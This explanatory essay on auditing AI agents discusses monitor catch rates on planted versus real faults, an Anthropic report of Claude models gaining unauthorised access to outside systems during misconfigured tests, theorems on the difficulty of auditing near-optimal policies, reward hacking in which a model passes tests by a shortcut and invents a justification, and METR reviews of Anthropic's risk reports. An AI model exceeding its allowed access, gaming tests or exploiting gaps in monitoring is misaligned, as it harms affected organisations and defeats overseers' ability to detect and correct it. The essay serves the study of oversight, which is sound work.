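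METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, ran a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The study assessed the risk from AI agents that these companies use internally. According to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), the monitoring systems caught more than 80 per cent of artificial scenarios.

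A monitor's catch rate on planted faults is a poor guide to its catch rate on real ones unless the two are equally easy to find. Suppose a monitor catches 80 per cent of planted faults and finds eight real ones in a month. If real faults are just as easy to catch, about ten occurred and the monitor missed two. If it catches only 20 per cent of real faults, about 40 occurred and it missed 32. Testing with planted faults cannot show which is true, because their designers could only plant faults they had thought of.

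Known real faults provide a more realistic test, but there are few of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking part in cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be simulations, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. It missed the fourth because it did not cover the set of transcripts containing it, much as an audit that starts every bus with a new engine never reaches mileage 5.

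Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four cases and no others as serious. Finding all four is encouraging, but a scan with only a 47 per cent chance of catching each such case would still do so about one time in 20. All four cases also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they may resemble one another more than any the scan missed.

### When many policies have the same payoff

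Two policies can earn the same payoff and still behave differently, so an auditor may want to know which policy an agent follows even if its score is excellent. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, prove that this can take a very large number of queries. A query here means asking what the policy does in one state. The auditor has M candidate policies, all equally likely, and must work out which one is in use. The theorem has two conditions:

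- All the candidates are optimal or nearly so, and their behaviour differs measurably when somebody follows them.
- In any one state, at most b of the candidates depart from a common answer.

Each query can therefore single out at most b candidates. After n queries, the probability of naming the right policy is at most

(n · b + 1) / M

where the 1 comes from a final guess. With 1,024 candidates and b = 1, an auditor needs 921 queries to succeed 90 per cent of the time. If every query could halve the list of candidates, ten would be enough. Each doubling of the list would add one query in that easy case, but it doubles the number in the hard case, which is why Shihab and colleagues call the difficulty exponential.

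The second condition is essential. An 8 × 8 grid has 3,432 shortest routes between opposite corners, but an auditor can follow a policy step by step and identify its route in 14 queries. The theorem does not prevent an audit when the auditor can check every state, as in the engine problem, where six queries reveal the whole policy. It also covers only auditors who query the policy for its actions, and someone who can examine the network itself might do better. It is hard to say how often large agents meet the conditions, and Shihab and colleagues do not claim that they usually do.

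An optimal reference policy with trusted behaviour would remove the difficulty, but nobody has one for a large agent. Suppose training subtracts a penalty from the payoff equal to λ times the distance between the agent's behaviour and the reference's. Any policy within α of the best penalised payoff then lies within α/λ of the reference. On a 6 × 6 grid with 252 shortest routes and α = 0.01, a λ of 0.02 leaves 16 possible routes and a λ of 0.1 leaves one.

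### When a small change in the reward changes the best action

At the switching boundaries in earlier sections, the best action jumps as the state, such as mileage or wealth, changes under a fixed objective. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses a different discontinuity, in which a slight change in the reward makes the best action jump at a fixed state.

If no reward changes by more than ε, no optimal action value changes by more than ε/(1 − γ). But where two actions are almost tied, even a tiny change can reverse their order. In the engine problem, if the price of a replacement falls from 5.62 to 5.60, the total discounted cost, counted from a replacement, falls only from 30.03 to 29.96, but the best action at mileage 3 switches from keeping the engine to replacing it.

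Both kinds of jump happen where two actions are equally good, but they mislead an auditor in different ways. At a boundary in the state space, one policy is correct, and a network may blur the boundary or misplace it. When two networks are trained on different rewards, each can be optimal for its own reward and still disagree with the other. For example, a network trained with a price of 5.60 would seem to make a mistake at mileage 3 if the reference used 5.62, although its choice would add less than 0.01 to the cost.

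The jump is much more serious if the reward leaves out something that matters. Suppose an agent can pass a set of software tests either by fixing a fault or by handling only the cases the tests cover. Both earn the same reward, although the user wants only the first. A bonus of 0.01 for shorter code could determine which one the optimal policy chooses. Xu uses this kind of tie to explain why a model rewarded only for correct final answers may reach them by a shortcut and then invent a justification. A small bonus can also break the tie in favor of the behavior the user wants.

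Xu proves that entropy regularisation, which adds a reward for acting randomly, makes the policy change gradually again. It works much like the taste shocks in economic models, but the resulting policy often picks the worse action when two are nearly tied. The analysis concerns exactly optimal policies, which training rarely finds, so it explains how abrupt changes in behaviour can arise but does not predict how often they will.

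### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Evaluators of the most capable models must judge them without any reference solution. In part of its August 2026 report, Anthropic considers whether its models could cause a catastrophe because they are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims it did not intend. It divides the argument into claims and grades them in words, for example calling it "unlikely" that the models have strong covert capabilities and "very unlikely" that they have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The evidence for the second claim includes experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training processes. Anthropic judged the overall risk to be low as of July 2026.

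Words like these have no common unit. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from an earlier generation of models "very low, but not fully negligible". The change from "very low" to "low" could mean that the risk grew, or only that different people chose the words or that the definition of the risk changed.

METR's evaluators examined this part of the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the low rating was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring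 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An argument from limited capabilities limits the harm an agent could do even with the worst choices, so it doesn't require knowing what the agent will choose. A bound on the largest action gap similarly limits the value loss of any policy. The limit on harm rises as models improve, so the argument has to be redone for each new model.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, which greatly affects how much weight their agreement deserves. Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluator starts with a 10 per cent probability that the risk is high, and that a review correctly reports a low risk 95 per cent of the time. If the review would miss a high risk only 5 per cent of the time, a favourable result lowers the probability to 0.6 per cent. If it would miss a high risk 60 per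 cent of the time, the probability falls only to about 7 per cent. Planting faults could in principle show how often a review misses a high risk, but only for the kinds of fault that were planted.

The review was "relatively lightweight" and was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR had far more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold for automating AI research.

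Greater access did not settle how to read the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. Outside readers cannot check METR's judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.
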